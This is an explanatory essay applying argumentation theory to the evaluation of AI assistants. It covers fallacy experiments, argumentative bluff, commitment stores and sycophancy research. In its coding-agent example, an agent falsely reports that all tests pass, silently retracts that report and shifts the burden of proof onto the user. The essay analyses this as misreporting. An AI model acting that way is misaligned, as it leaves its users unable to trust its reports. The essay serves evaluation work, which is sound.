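| 10. Language use | Write clearly, and interpret the other party's words with care | "Going cashless can lift takings by up to 20 per cent." | The sentence alone: "up to" includes zero |

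Half of these breaches can't be detected without reading the rest of the conversation. For example, the sentence about regulars who carry cards breaks no rule if Dana has agreed that regulars carry them. A checker that reads one sentence at a time will therefore miss some breaches and flag acceptable remarks.

Even where the table says "the sentence alone", the sentence is only a reason to suspect a fallacy. In *Reasonableness in Situated Discourse*, van Eemeren holds that an isolated example of a fallacy is clear only if its context leaves no doubt. If Dana had just joked about being scared of her own card reader, the remark about frightened owners might be banter.

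The rules contain no separate ban on false statements. If the assistant invents a statistic and Dana questions it, the assistant has to defend the statistic like any other claim. But if she doesn't question it, the discussion may follow the rules and still reach a wrong conclusion. Anyone who uses the checklist on AI output also has to check the facts.

The rules also help organize the traditional list of fallacies. In 1970 the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin pointed out that textbooks defined fallacies as arguments that seem valid but aren't, then gave examples that didn't fit, such as circular reasoning, which is logically valid. The ten rules instead explain each fallacy by the rule it breaks. A misuse of authority breaks rule 2 if the speaker offers only a personal guarantee, rule 4 if the speaker parades their own qualities, and rule 8 if the speaker cites someone who is no expert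 on the subject. All three share the Latin name *argumentum ad verecundiam*, but an assistant would have to correct the first by giving reasons, the second by giving relevant reasons, and the third by finding a better source.

Van Eemeren and Garssen add some faults that were missing from the older lists. One is protecting a claim from all possible criticism. If the assistant tells Dana that no well-run café has ever lost money by going cashless, it can dismiss every counterexample as a badly run café. Another is treating a successful defence as proof. Even if the assistant answers all of Dana's objections, its advice could still be wrong, because she may not have thought of the strongest objection.

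Some criteria depend on what the parties have agreed. In an ordinary conversation, van Eemeren says, an appeal to authority is sound if the speakers have agreed to accept that kind of authority. If they have agreed on nothing, the appeal breaks no rule yet, but the other party may make its legitimacy a new topic of discussion. Most users are in the second situation, since few people agree with a chatbot in advance on which sources to trust. So the assistant may cite a trade association to Dana, but if she asks why she should believe the association, the assistant has to give her a reason.

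### Strategic manoeuvring

People who argue usually want to be reasonable and also want to get their way. Strategic manoeuvring is the attempt to do both, and van Eemeren distinguishes three aspects of it. Arguers choose which points to raise, adapt them to the audience and decide how to present them. The assistant could legitimately open with queueing times because they favour its case, mention that Dana would get home earlier because she has complained about long days, and describe cashing up as "an hour of coins every night".

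In the confrontation stage, the assistant can try to make the disagreement about speed rather than lost customers. In the opening stage, it can look for helpful concessions or try to place the burden of proof on Dana, so that she has to defend keeping cash. In the argumentation stage, it picks its most convincing case, and in the concluding stage, it presses for a verdict in its favour.

The manoeuvring derails when the wish to persuade leads an arguer to break a rule. If Dana has said that a third of her takings are in cash, and the assistant has accepted this, it can't then call her cash customers "a handful". The phrase is vivid, like the one about the coins, but it denies something both had accepted.

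One of van Eemeren's examples comes from the Canadian House of Commons in 1970. Prime Minister Trudeau, resisting a request to send an information-gathering team to Biafra in a government plane, said the plane would have to refuel in the middle of the Atlantic. An MP named Hees, who had a reputation for drinking, replied that he had bought the plane for the government and knew it could make the flight with the proper stops. Trudeau said it wouldn't need to stop if Hees came along and breathed into the tank. Van Eemeren counts this as a breach of the freedom rule, because the remark made it practically impossible for Hees to keep up his objection. It also spared Trudeau from having to defend his claim about refuelling.

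Derailments are easy to miss because every fallacy resembles some sound arguments. A politician may fairly call an opponent unreliable if reliability is the issue. The communication scholar Sally Jackson has pointed out that listeners also tend to assume that someone who gives reasons is being reasonable. AI assistants give reasons for almost everything, so they probably benefit from this assumption more than most speakers.

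### How ordinary people judge breaches

From 1996 to 2008, the Conceptions of Reasonableness project tested whether ordinary arguers accept these rules. As van Eemeren and Garssen explain, the researchers thought the rules were too abstract to ask people about directly, so they showed them short dialogues between two speakers and asked how reasonable a particular contribution was, from 1 (very unreasonable) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (very reasonable). Each fallacy appeared in several dialogues, and the researchers mixed in sound moves that resembled the fallacies. They set the dialogues in domestic, political or scientific contexts, avoided loaded topics and made every fallacy a clear case.

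The project covered 24 types of fallacy. These are some of the average scores:

| Type of move | Fallacy | Sound counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | 1.86 | 5.41 |
| Treating a claim as true because nobody has disproved it | 2.56 | 5.56 |
| Protecting a claim from all criticism | 2.68 | 4.67 |
| Appeal to popular opinion | 2.77 | 5.88 |
| Abusive personal attack | 2.91 | 5.29 |
| Presenting a claim as self-evident | 3.04 | 4.68 |
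| Indirect threat | 3.72 | 5.41 |
| Casting suspicion on the other party's motives | 3.89 | 5.29 |
| Pointing out that the other party is inconsistent (*tu quoque*, "you too") | 4.45 | 5.29 |

People rated every fallacy below its sound counterpart, and *tu quoque* was the only one to score above the neutral point. *The Disguised Ad Baculum Fallacy Empirically Investigated* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, 2015) reports that people nevertheless reject *tu quoque* in scientific discussions. The researchers repeated some of the tests with people from the Netherlands, Britain, Germany, Spain and Indonesia, so the pattern is not limited to Dutch students.

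AI assistants seldom threaten anyone, but they seem more likely to present a claim as self-evident or protect it from criticism. People can still tell these two fallacies from their counterparts, but they are less emphatic about the difference. The gap is two points or less, compared with about three and a half for a direct threat.

The project tested only four of the ten rules: freedom, the obligation to defend, argument schemes and concluding. It left out false starting points and disowned assumptions, which are among the hardest breaches to see without the whole conversation. It also left out misrepresenting what the other party said. Younis (2026) has since tested this in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, using three experiments with 200 people each. Participants read dialogues about which of two charities deserved a donation. The second speaker restated the first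 speaker's position accurately, distorted it, or did not restate it.

People rated the distorting speaker about 0.7 points less reasonable than the others on the scale from the earlier project, and almost 0.4 points less trustworthy on another 7-point scale. But distortion did not significantly affect how much the speaker persuaded them or which charity they said they would choose. Younis suggests this is because the speaker's own supporting arguments were the same in every version, and people judged the case separately from the speaker's conduct.

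If people react to AI systems in the same way, developers who ask raters which answer convinced them will not penalise a model for distorting a user's objection. They have a better chance of catching the distortion if they ask which answer treated the objection reasonably.

### Fallacies in polite wording

Fallacies often succeed even though people consistently reject them in experiments, partly because the experiments used clear cases, while speakers who want to win have good reason to disguise their fallacies. Van Eemeren and colleagues tested this with threats phrased as advice. Threats and advice both have the form "do this, or something bad will happen". In advice, the bad thing would happen whatever the speaker did, but in a threat, the speaker would cause it. A speaker can therefore disguise a threat by making it seem that someone else would cause the consequence.

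In one of their dialogues, an actress complains that her costume makes her look fat. The stage manager advises her to put it on, since it would be a nuisance to look for another leading actress. In a dialogue with an open threat, an employee who wants a promotion mentions that he knows about his employer's creative tax returns. Even this threat is only a hint, and earlier studies had found that people judge hints more mildly than direct threats. Using hints therefore made it harder for the researchers to find a difference between open and disguised threats.

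In both experiments, students rated disguised threats as more reasonable than open ones. In the first, 93 Dutch secondary school students gave the open threats an average of 2.81 and the disguised ones 4.39, while sound arguments scored above 5. In the second, 128 older students read new dialogues and gave the open threats 2.74 and the disguised ones 3.76. The disguise brought the threats only close to the neutral point, where people aren't sure whether to object. *For your own good* (2026) reports a replication in China that confirmed the original result.

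Personal attacks benefit from a similar disguise. *The disguised 'abusive ad hominem' empirically investigated* (2012) describes two experiments in which people judged an attack less harshly when it looked like a critical question about someone's claim to authority. *Are Insinuated Ad Hominem Arguments Rhetorically Effective?* (2025) cites earlier studies in which speakers who insinuated a personal attack seemed more persuasive and trustworthy than those who made it openly, but only under certain conditions.

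Another disguise depends on ambiguity. Arguing that a claim is false because its truth would be unpleasant is a fallacy, but arguing against an action because its results would be unpleasant is often sensible. A phrase such as "we shouldn't see it as" can express either argument. *And then you are left holding the baby!* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2019) gives an example from a dialogue about whether men are more rational than women. One speaker says that rationality "cannot be seen as" a male property, because that would give men an unintended advantage in job applications. That is a good reason not to treat men as more rational, but it has no bearing on whether they are. In a small experiment with 31 adults, open versions of this fallacy scored 2.10 for reasonableness and disguised ones 3.13. Participants still considered the disguised versions unreasonable, which suggests that ambiguity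 is a weaker disguise than advice.

The speakers in these dialogues were people, so applying the results to AI is an inference. It is still worrying, because the disguises resemble the way assistants normally write. Van Eemeren and colleagues list phrases such as "I would recommend" and "if I were you" as signs of advice, and suggest that a speaker could hide the pressure in a threat by stressing that the other person is completely free to decide. The assistant in the first section did this when it said that the homeowner was free to keep the boiler but would have to defend that choice to the family.

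Raters can check a reply by restating it bluntly and seeing what reasons remain. The boiler reply becomes "your family will blame you", which is no reason to think that a heat pump will warm the house. If the assistant had written, "You're free to keep the boiler, of course, but the manufacturer stops making parts for it next year", the blunt version would still contain a reason. Flagging phrases such as "I would recommend" would be useless, because most sentences that begin that way are just recommendations. Raters who judge a reply only in its original wording are likely to be too generous to smooth writing, which most current models produce.

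### Argumentative bluff

Speakers can discourage objections by sounding confident. An argumentative bluff is an argument that a speaker presents as stronger than they have grounds to think it is. Van Laar introduced the idea to explain why politicians who argue to win get away with weak arguments in front of an audience.

Van Laar says that presenting an argument implies it would survive a challenge. In a Dutch parliamentary debate in 2008, Geert Wilders argued that each non-Western immigrant family cost 230,000 euros and that the "multicultural project" therefore cost 100 billion. Van Laar points out that this argument makes anyone who rejects the conclusion look as though they can't accept arithmetic. A speaker can raise the stakes by adding "of course" or by immediately using the disputed conclusion as a premise for something else, and can lower them by adding "probably".

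The opponent has to decide whether to call the bluff. A successful challenge makes the opponent look sharp, but a failed one invites ridicule, and letting the claim stand gives away a point. Van Laar describes this choice in words, but it can also take the form of an inequality. It pays to challenge only if

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*C* > −*L*

where *p* is the chance that the challenge succeeds, *G* is the gain if it does, *C* is the cost if it fails and *L* is the loss from letting the claim stand. The left side is what the opponent can expect on average from challenging, and the right side is the result of keeping quiet.

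Suppose an opponent's challenge has a 60 per cent chance of success. The opponent gains 4 if it succeeds, loses 6 (*C*) if it fails, and loses 1 by staying silent. The left side is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0, which is more than −1, so the opponent should speak up. Now the speaker adds "of course, as any economist knows", which would make a failed challenge more embarrassing and raises *C* to 10. The left side falls to 2.4 − 4 = −1.6, which is less than −1, so the opponent should stay silent, even though the argument is no better and a challenge would still have a 60 per cent chance of success.

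Rearranging the inequality shows how likely success has to be before a challenge pays:

*p* > (*C* − *L*) / (*G* + *C*)

With *C* at 6 this threshold is 0.5, and with *C* at 10 it is about 0.64. If the penalty for a failed challenge is smaller than the penalty for letting the claim stand, the threshold falls below zero and it is always better to ask. Van Laar thinks a critical discussion should be like this, with no heavy penalty for a criticism that turns out to be wrong.

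A private conversation with an AI assistant should come close to that ideal. Dana has no audience to laugh at her, and typing "how do you know?" takes a few seconds, so *C* is small. *L* is large because she will lose the customers if the advice is bad. If *C* is 1, *L* is 3 and *G* is 4, she should challenge no matter how unlikely she is to succeed.

But Dana acts on her own estimates of these numbers. If the assistant seems to know far more about payments than she does, she may put her chance of success at 20 per cent. If she assumes the claim is true, she will see no loss in accepting it and little to gain from questioning it. With *p* at 0.2, *G* and *C* both at 1 and *L* at 0, the left side is −0.6 and the right side is 0, so she says nothing. A confident tone can have this effect by changing her estimates of *p* and *L*, without making a failed challenge more embarrassing.

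Dana's chance of success may also be low for a reason unrelated to the merits. A fluent model can answer nearly any question with another plausible paragraph, and she has to judge that answer herself. A politician who makes a good challenge, by contrast, can win over the audience even if the opponent never concedes.

In Van Laar's account, a speaker who bluffs all the time will lose, because opponents notice and start challenging everything. This safeguard works between politicians who face each other every week. It works less well when each user starts from scratch and never hears how the assistant held up when other people questioned it. The developer is better placed to notice bluffing, since it can test the same claim in many conversations.

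Van Laar defines bluffing as intentional, and intent would be hard to establish for a language model. But he also translates bluffs into rule violations, which don't depend on intent. A speaker who presents a doubtful premise as common ground breaks the starting point rule, and one who overstates how strongly the premises support the conclusion breaks a rule about reasoning.

### "Reasonable parrots"

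Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025) want to build these norms into AI systems from the start. In *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, they propose models that help people argue better and do not try to persuade them of a decision. The name refers to the description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which string words together by probability without understanding them. A reasonable parrot would still work this way, but it would follow three principles. Its arguments would fit the task and context (relevance), it would back up its claims with evidence (responsibility), and it would keep the conversation open (freedom).

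Musi and colleagues give the example of a child who asks ChatGPT how to convince their parents to buy a new smartphone. ChatGPT suggested showing a real need, pointing out practical benefits and choosing the right moment. Musi and colleagues find fault with this answer at all four stages of a critical discussion. ChatGPT didn't question the child's position or ask why the child wanted the phone. Its arguments were one-sided, and it treated the conclusion as fixed. When the researchers asked in the third person whether a child should buy a new iPhone, ChatGPT replied that this depended on factors such as the child's maturity and the family's finances.

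This criticism seems too harsh. The child wanted help making a case and got it, much like the student in the last section who asked for an essay against cars. The child and ChatGPT had no disagreement for a critical discussion to resolve. An assistant might do well to ask the user's age, but failing to ask breaks none of the ten rules.

To illustrate their idea, Musi and colleagues wrote a prompt that makes one model play four parrots. The Socratic parrot questions starting points, the Cynical parrot attacks claims and arguments, the Eclectic parrot suggests alternatives, and the Aristotelian parrot looks for weak reasoning and fallacies. They tried the prompt on GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, which newer models have since overtaken. The first two used all four parrots, while Llama used only the Socratic and Cynical ones. All three asked the child why a new phone was necessary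 and challenged the answer that all the child's friends had one. These are demonstrations, and Musi and colleagues did not measure whether they helped anyone reason better.

One exchange also shows how easily a fallacy label can be misapplied. The child said their friends all had new smartphones and their own was a bit old, and Claude's Aristotelian parrot called this an "appeal to popularity". That fallacy means treating a claim as right because many people believe it. The child may only have meant that it is hard to keep up with friends on an old phone, which is a practical reason and might be a good one.

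A design that mostly asks questions also has a drawback for people who want advice. The burden of proof falls on whoever makes a claim, so an assistant that only questions others never has to defend anything. Dana asked what she should do about cash, and four parrots asking why she wants to know would be tiresome. But the prompt also allows the parrots to challenge each other, which may be the more useful part of the idea. One parrot could recommend going cashless, and another could ask in front of Dana what happens to the third of her takings that comes in cash. Bluffs work when the listener can't think of an objection or fears looking foolish by raising one, and here the second parrot would raise it for her.

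### Honest mistakes and one-sided patterns

The main objection to using the rules as a test for eristic argument is that honest people often break them. They misremember what someone said, draw invalid conclusions and write vaguely when they are tired. A breach shows that a move was unreasonable, but not that the speaker was arguing to win. If the assistant misstates Dana's view once, it may have misread her message.

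Several breaches together are better evidence than one, provided that each could have helped either side. A misquotation can help either side, but a refusal to defend a claim always protects whoever made the claim, so its direction reveals little. Suppose the assistant misstates what Dana said, or what a source reports, eight times in a long conversation. If honest mistakes were equally likely to help either side, and independent of each other, all eight would favour the assistant's recommendation in only one of 256 such conversations. The real probability is higher because one early misreading can cause several later errors, but a consistent direction still needs an explanation.

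It also helps to see what happens when the assistant starts from the opposite recommendation. If its errors favour going cashless even after it has advised Dana to keep taking cash, it probably has a bias about payments. If they favour whichever side it has taken, they serve to win the argument.

Dana can also learn from how the assistant responds to a correction. She can remind it that her cash customers account for a third of her takings. After an honest mistake, that should settle the matter. If the assistant calls them "a handful" again two replies later, it may have lost track of a long conversation, but then it should also forget some of the facts that help its case. If it forgets only her cash customers and always remembers how much she hates counting coins, its mistakes serve its recommendation.

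## Tracking what an AI asserts, concedes and withdraws

To show that an assistant has dropped Dana's correction, an evaluator needs a record of what she said and how the assistant answered. A commitment store, the running list of what a speaker still stands by, provides that record. Logicians have worked out rules for updating it, and the evaluator can use them to catch ways of dodging an objection that look harmless in a single reply.

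### Explicit and hidden commitments

The idea of tracking what a speaker asserts, concedes and withdraws comes from Charles Hamblin's 1970 book *Fallacies*. *Special Issue on Charles Hamblin* (Walton and Johnson, 2011) contrasts his approach with the usual picture of a rational person who privately updates beliefs and desires. In Hamblin's picture, two people take turns, and each move adds propositions to a store or removes them. The store may differ from what the speaker believes, as when a guilty defendant maintains that he is innocent.

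The record also helps settle whether a question is fair. "Have you stopped cheating on your income tax returns?" is the textbook trick question, but Walton points out that it is reasonable if the person has already admitted to cheating.

Hamblin's dialogue game was designed for exchanging information and had no rules for winning or losing, so a player could answer "no commitment" to every question. To fix this, Walton split the commitment store into a light side, which contains explicit commitments, and a dark side, which contains hidden ones that other people can only infer from a speaker's general position or actions. For example, when the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, proposed a much larger national health-care system, critics said that conservatives should oppose government services that private firms can provide. They inferred this commitment from the foundation's conservatism,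 whatever it had said on record.

A player who suspects a hidden commitment can ask about it. Under Walton's rule, if the other player answers "no commitment" but the proposition is on the dark side, it moves at once to the light side. The player who denied it may be unable to retract it immediately, and the opponent can use it as a premise. In a game where each player has to prove a thesis from the other's commitments, a player can therefore lose by falsely denying a commitment.

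The rule requires the dark side to be a definite list. Real conversations don't supply one, so a careless analyst could attribute almost any commitment to a speaker. AI agents often leave better evidence than people do. If a coding agent has accepted project instructions that define "finished" as passing every test, and later denies agreeing to that standard, the evaluator can copy the sentence from the instructions into the agent's explicit store. Without such written evidence, asking the agent is safer than inferring its commitments.

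### Prakken's six moves

*Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) reviewed the rule systems that logicians and computer scientists had built for persuasion dialogues and listed the six most common moves. Here *p* stands for any proposition.

| Move | What the speaker does | Effect on the speaker's store | Usual replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Asserts *p* | Adds *p* | Challenge *p*, claim the opposite, or concede *p* |
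| Why | Challenges *p* and asks for reasons | None | Give reasons for *p*, or retract it |
| Since | Gives reasons for *p* | Adds the reasons | Challenge or concede any of the reasons |
| Concede | Admits *p* | Adds *p* | None |
| Retract | Withdraws *p*, or declines to commit to it | Removes *p* if it was there | None |
| Question | Asks whether the other party accepts *p* | None | Claim *p*, claim the opposite, or decline to commit |

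A speaker can properly answer a challenge to a claim only by giving a reason for it or retracting it, so a program can check for either reply to see whether the speaker has met the duty to defend the claim. The program should look beyond the next turn, because many systems let a speaker postpone a reply that another argument may make unnecessary. An evaluator can leave the challenge open and count it as unanswered if, before giving either reply, the speaker relies on the claim again or the conversation ends.

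The systems differ on some points that matter for AI. Walton and Krabbe distinguish assertions from concessions, and require a speaker to defend only assertions. If an assistant grants for the sake of argument that Dana's customers are loyal, she can use that concession against it but can't demand proof. An older system by the logician Jim Mackenzie treats silence as consent, so a speaker's claim also commits the listener until the listener challenges it. That would be a bad rule for chatbots, because an answer containing forty claims would commit the user to every one she didn't have time to question.

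### A coding agent that calls its task finished

Leila has asked a coding agent to add refunds to an online shop. In turn 1 she asks whether the feature is finished, and in turn 2 the agent says that it is and that all the tests pass. Leila has just run the tests, so in turn 3 she replies that three of them fail and asks why the agent calls the feature finished. In turn 4 the agent answers that the feature is finished because those failures come from the test server. In turn 5 she asks how it knows that. In turn 6 it tells her to show it the faulty line if she thinks the code is at fault.

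| Turn | Moves | The agent's store afterwards | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question | Empty | |
| 2 | Two claims | Feature finished; all tests pass | |
| 3 | Claim that three tests fail; challenge to "finished" | No change | Challenge open |
| 4 | Reason for "finished" | Feature finished; all tests pass; server caused the failures | Silent withdrawal |
| 5 | Challenge to "server caused the failures" | No change | Challenge open |
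| 6 | Challenge to something Leila never claimed | No change | Unanswered challenge; shifted burden of proof |

In turn 4, the agent silently withdraws its test report. By explaining "those failures", it assumes that some tests failed, which contradicts what it said in turn 2. It never explicitly retracts the report, so the report stays in the store. A false test report is a worse fault than an optimistic view of what counts as finished, and someone who read only turn 4 wouldn't know the agent had given a false report. Mackenzie's system and Walton and Krabbe's both have a move for this situation, "resolve", by which one speaker demands that the other sort out an inconsistency.

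In turn 6, the agent doesn't answer Leila's last question, since it neither gives a reason for blaming the server nor withdraws that explanation. It also shifts the burden of proof to Leila. Her store contains only the claim that three tests fail, which she can support by pasting in the output. The agent should provide evidence for the cause because it blamed the server, whereas Leila never said that the code was at fault.

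It is sometimes fair to ask the challenger for a reason. Prakken notes that a speaker can avoid losing by challenging one premise after another, and that one remedy is a third party with the power to reverse the burden of proof. Leila had asked only once, but if she had rejected the server's log, then a second log, then a colleague's account of the crash, the agent could fairly have asked what she thought was wrong with them.

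In turn 6, the agent could have replied in good faith with one concession and three retractions: "You're right that three tests fail, and I was wrong to say they all pass. I haven't checked the server, so I take that back too, and I shouldn't have called the feature finished."

To retract its claim, the agent would have had to withdraw more than the word "finished". In Walton and Krabbe's system, speakers who give a reason also commit themselves to the step from that reason to the conclusion, and a retraction succeeds only if the remaining commitments no longer imply the withdrawn claim. If the agent still holds that the server caused the failures, and that the feature is finished if the server caused them, it is still committed to the feature being finished. When an AI system says "you're right", an evaluator should therefore check whether it has given up any of its reasons, because a system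 that keeps them all is likely to reassert the conclusion.

### Scoring debates by who gives in

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* applies Prakken's rules to whole debates. PERSUASIO keeps a commitment store for each debater, and a debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own. If neither has lost after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes when a person is taking part, the debate is a draw.

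The researchers ran 192 debates on government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Of these, 144 were between models, 36 between a person and a model, and 12 between people. The 22 debaters were 13 computer science students and nine AI configurations. Three models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium) each debated in three configurations: alone, as a team of agents that drafted and selected sentences, and as a team that could also look up examples in a database of political arguments.

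Separately, 3,234 British readers compared pairs of four-turn excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker. They made 9,702 judgements. The researchers then turned both the debate results and the readers' choices into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater *i* a strength *θᵢ* such that

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = e^*θᵢ* / (e^*θᵢ* + e^*θⱼ*)

Two equally strong debaters each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. If one is stronger, its odds of winning grow with the gap in strength.

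The readers put all nine AI configurations in the top nine places. The formal ranking was more mixed, as a selection shows:

| Debater | Readers' ranking | Formal ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, team with database | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, team with database | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o alone | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium alone | 8 | 2 |
| The student readers liked best | 10 | 20 |
| The student who came first formally | 15 | 1 |

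The two debaters that readers found most persuasive fell to the middle of the formal ranking. The AI configurations as a group fell less, from an average of 5th place with readers to 8th under formal scoring, while the students rose from an average of 16th to about 14th. Three of the nine AI configurations rose. One of them, Mistral Medium on its own, rose to second, but this is weak evidence because it never debated a person. The researchers ran no significance tests.

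The readers seldom agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, was 0.188. Yet the rankings from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers were all very close to the overall ranking, because each pair of debaters received 42 judgements and individual differences largely averaged out. A large crowd can therefore give a developer a stable answer about which model sounds more persuasive, but any single rater's verdict is weak evidence.

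### Does the score favour stubborn debaters?

These debates are pure persuasion by Prakken's definition, meaning that only the speakers' own commitments decide the outcome. A debater that never gives up its opening claim therefore can't lose.

For example, two debaters might each face ten opponents who never concede, four of whom have a decisive argument. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. The first debater concedes to the four opponents with decisive arguments and draws with the other six, scoring 3 out of 10. The second ignores the decisive arguments and draws all ten debates, scoring 5. The formal ranking would put the second debater higher, although it argued in worse faith.

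The study's published results don't show whether models lost by conceding or by retracting, or what prompted them to do so. Each model judged for itself whether it had lost. The prompts included the rule that a model would win if its opponent gave in, and the prompt for the agent that picked each team's sentences ranked conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves. A loss might mean that a model recognised a better argument, that it was too agreeable, or that the software, which often mislabels moves, labelled a polite phrase as a concession. The researchers warn that models may differ in how willing they are to concede, and suggest comparing the results with those of a neutral judge.

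Under other scoring rules, a participant can lose without ever conceding. In a framework by Prakken, most moves either attack an earlier move or surrender to it. A move is "in" if the other side has surrendered to it or if no attack on it is "in". Otherwise it is "out".

In Leila's conversation, the labels are worked out backwards from the last turn. Nobody has answered her turn 5 challenge, so it is in and the server explanation is out. That explanation was the only answer to her turn 3 challenge, so that challenge is in, and the agent's claim that the feature is finished is out. The agent is losing although it has conceded nothing. If it produced a log showing that the server had crashed, then until Leila found fault with the log, every label would flip and the agent would be winning.

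This rule removes the reward for refusing to concede but rewards endless questioning, because each new "why?" makes a claim count as undefended until someone answers. Besides a referee, Prakken suggests fixing in advance some facts that neither side may dispute. For a coding agent, these could include the test results.

### A challenge test

Counting concessions doesn't show whether they were deserved, but an evaluator can test this by raising objections whose quality is known beforehand. After the model makes a claim, the evaluator raises a sound objection in one copy of the conversation and an unsound one in another. For example, a coding agent that says its refund feature is finished should withdraw the claim when told "three tests fail, and your instructions say they must all pass", but not when told "the code has no comments, so refunds can't work".

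Let *s* be the percentage of sound objections after which the model revises its claim, and *u* the percentage of unsound ones. The score is

*D* = *s* − *u*

A perfect model scores 100. A score of 0 means that the quality of the objection makes no difference, and a negative score means that bad objections work better than good ones. Three invented models show why the two percentages matter as well as the score:

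| Model | *s* | *u* | *D* | Average of *s* and *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 80 | 15 | 65 | 47.5 |
| Sycophantic | 90 | 85 | 5 | 87.5 |
| Immovable | 8 | 5 | 3 | 6.5 |

The sycophantic model accepts sound objections most often, and the immovable one resists unsound objections most often, so anyone who measured only one of these would pick the wrong model. *D* is far lower for both than for the responsive model, but it doesn't distinguish between them. With 100 objections of each kind, the margin of error is about 9 points for the sycophantic model and 7 for the immovable one, so neither score is clearly different from zero. The average shows which problem a low-scoring model has, since the sycophantic model concedes to nearly every objection and the immovable one to almost none.

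The sound and unsound objections should match in length, tone and confidence, or the model may be reacting to the style. A sound objection should also be strong enough to overturn the claim, because a model may rightly concede a minor point and keep its conclusion. The evaluator needs a strict definition of revising. A model hasn't revised anything if it writes "great point" and repeats its advice, or if it withdraws its conclusion but keeps all the reasons for it.

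### How models respond to rebuttal

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, ran an experiment very close to this test. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions on logic, medicine, common sense and academic subjects, then challenged each model's answer with a different answer from another model. The original answer was right in about half the cases, and the challenger's was right in the rest. Their "correction rate" is the percentage of wrong answers that a model replaced with the challenger's, minus the percentage of right answers that it replaced in the same way.

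They worded the challenges in several ways. These are the averages for four of them, along with a version in which the model saw both answers side by side and acted as a judge:

| Challenge | Adopted when the model had been wrong (%) | Adopted when it had been right (%) | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other model's full reasoning | 66.4 | 45.2 | 21.1 |
| The other answer, in a formal request to assess it | 31.7 | 16.4 | 15.2 |
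| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 64.5 | 42.5 | 22.0 |
| "The answer should be C." | 92.9 | 75.7 | 17.1 |
| Both answers side by side | – | – | 24.6 |

The models adopted the user's answer in 84.5 per cent of cases when told simply "The answer should be C", without reasons, but in only 56.1 per cent when they received a full chain of reasoning. The low correction rate shows that most of the extra agreement was indiscriminate.

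All three invented models have rough counterparts here, although no real model did nearly as well as the responsive one. GPT-4.1 had the best correction rate of any model under any rebuttal, at 35.5. Llama 3.3 70B was almost purely sycophantic when told what the answer should be, giving up 97.8 per cent of its wrong answers and 97.5 per cent of its right ones. GPT-4o mini looked immovable when it received the other answer in a formal request, giving up 5.3 per cent of its wrong answers and 2.8 per cent of its right ones. But when a casual user told it what the answer should be, it gave up 79.0 and 61.2 per cent respectively. An evaluator who used only one wording could have concluded that the model was stubborn or that it was spineless, depending on the wording.

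Newer models have replaced all eight, so these figures are more useful for showing how to run the test than for describing current assistants. Multiple-choice questions also have an answer key, which most advice doesn't. Still, the models were somewhat sensitive to the quality of the reasoning. Kim and Khashabi had another model score the reasoning on both sides in 319 cases. When a model changed its answer, the rebuttal had scored 0.89 points higher than the original on a 25-point scale, and when it kept its answer, the original had scored 2.58 points higher.

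The side-by-side result suggests that users who think an assistant is wrong could open a new conversation, paste in its answer and their own without saying whose is whose, and ask which is better. This removes some of the pressure on the assistant to agree with them.

Kim and Khashabi also looked at how the models changed their answers. Earlier research had found that models apologised when challenged, but these models seldom did. Instead, they would "warp or discard" their original reasoning to fit the user's view. This is silent withdrawal, as in Leila's conversation, and an evaluator who records only the final answer can easily miss it. A commitment store would still contain the old reasons, so the evaluator could check what had happened to them.

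### Training models to accept only good corrections

A developer who sees the sycophantic model's results might train it to hold its position when challenged. Too much of this training could make the model immovable. A fall in *u* from 85 to 5 would look like a large improvement, but if *s* also fell from 90 to 8, *D* would drop from 5 to 3.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) measures how many correct answers a model abandons after several turns of misleading persuasion, and how many wrong answers it corrects after several turns of good guidance. It also introduces Holistic, a training dataset with three kinds of example. The first kind rewards a correct answer before any persuasion starts. The "resist" examples reward the model for refuting a misleading argument and keeping its correct answer. The "relent" examples reward it for accepting a good argument and correcting itself, so that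 it doesn't learn to refuse every attempt to change its answer.

It makes sense to measure over several turns, because a user who gets nowhere with a bad objection may repeat it. If the responsive model has a 15 per cent chance of giving way each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it gives way at least once in five attempts is

1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.56

If each attempt were independent, a model that resists an unsound objection 85 per cent of the time would give in to a persistent user more often than not. In practice, earlier attempts affect later ones. A model that has already explained why an objection fails may find it easier to say so again, or it may treat the repetition as a sign that the user is annoyed. An evaluator can test which happens by repeating the objection with no new content. Since the repetition adds nothing to the user's case, any extra revisions are a response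 to pressure.

### Positions that drift over long conversations

Models can also shift their positions without facing a decisive objection. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one supporting a statement and the other opposing it. After every turn, each model rated its own stance from 1 to 5 in a questionnaire.

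Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral, whichever side they were assigned. Some GPT models assigned to oppose the statement became more supportive of it. Grok held a strongly supportive position throughout. This may reflect its default leaning rather than resistance to changing position, because it also leaned towards support when it was assigned no side.

Ko and Geiping also compared what each model was saying by the end of these debates with what it said by the end of debates with a copy of itself. A score of 0 means the partner did not influence the model, and 1 means the model moved all the way to where the partner usually ends up. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku 0.266. But the measure picks up style as well as opinion, so a model could score highly by copying its partner's phrasing without accepting any of its arguments.

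A forceful tone didn't prevent agreement. When two copies of Nvidia's Nemotron model argued opposite sides of a debate, a judge model gave them 0.84 out of 1 for both intensity and agreement, but only 0.03 for rebuttal.

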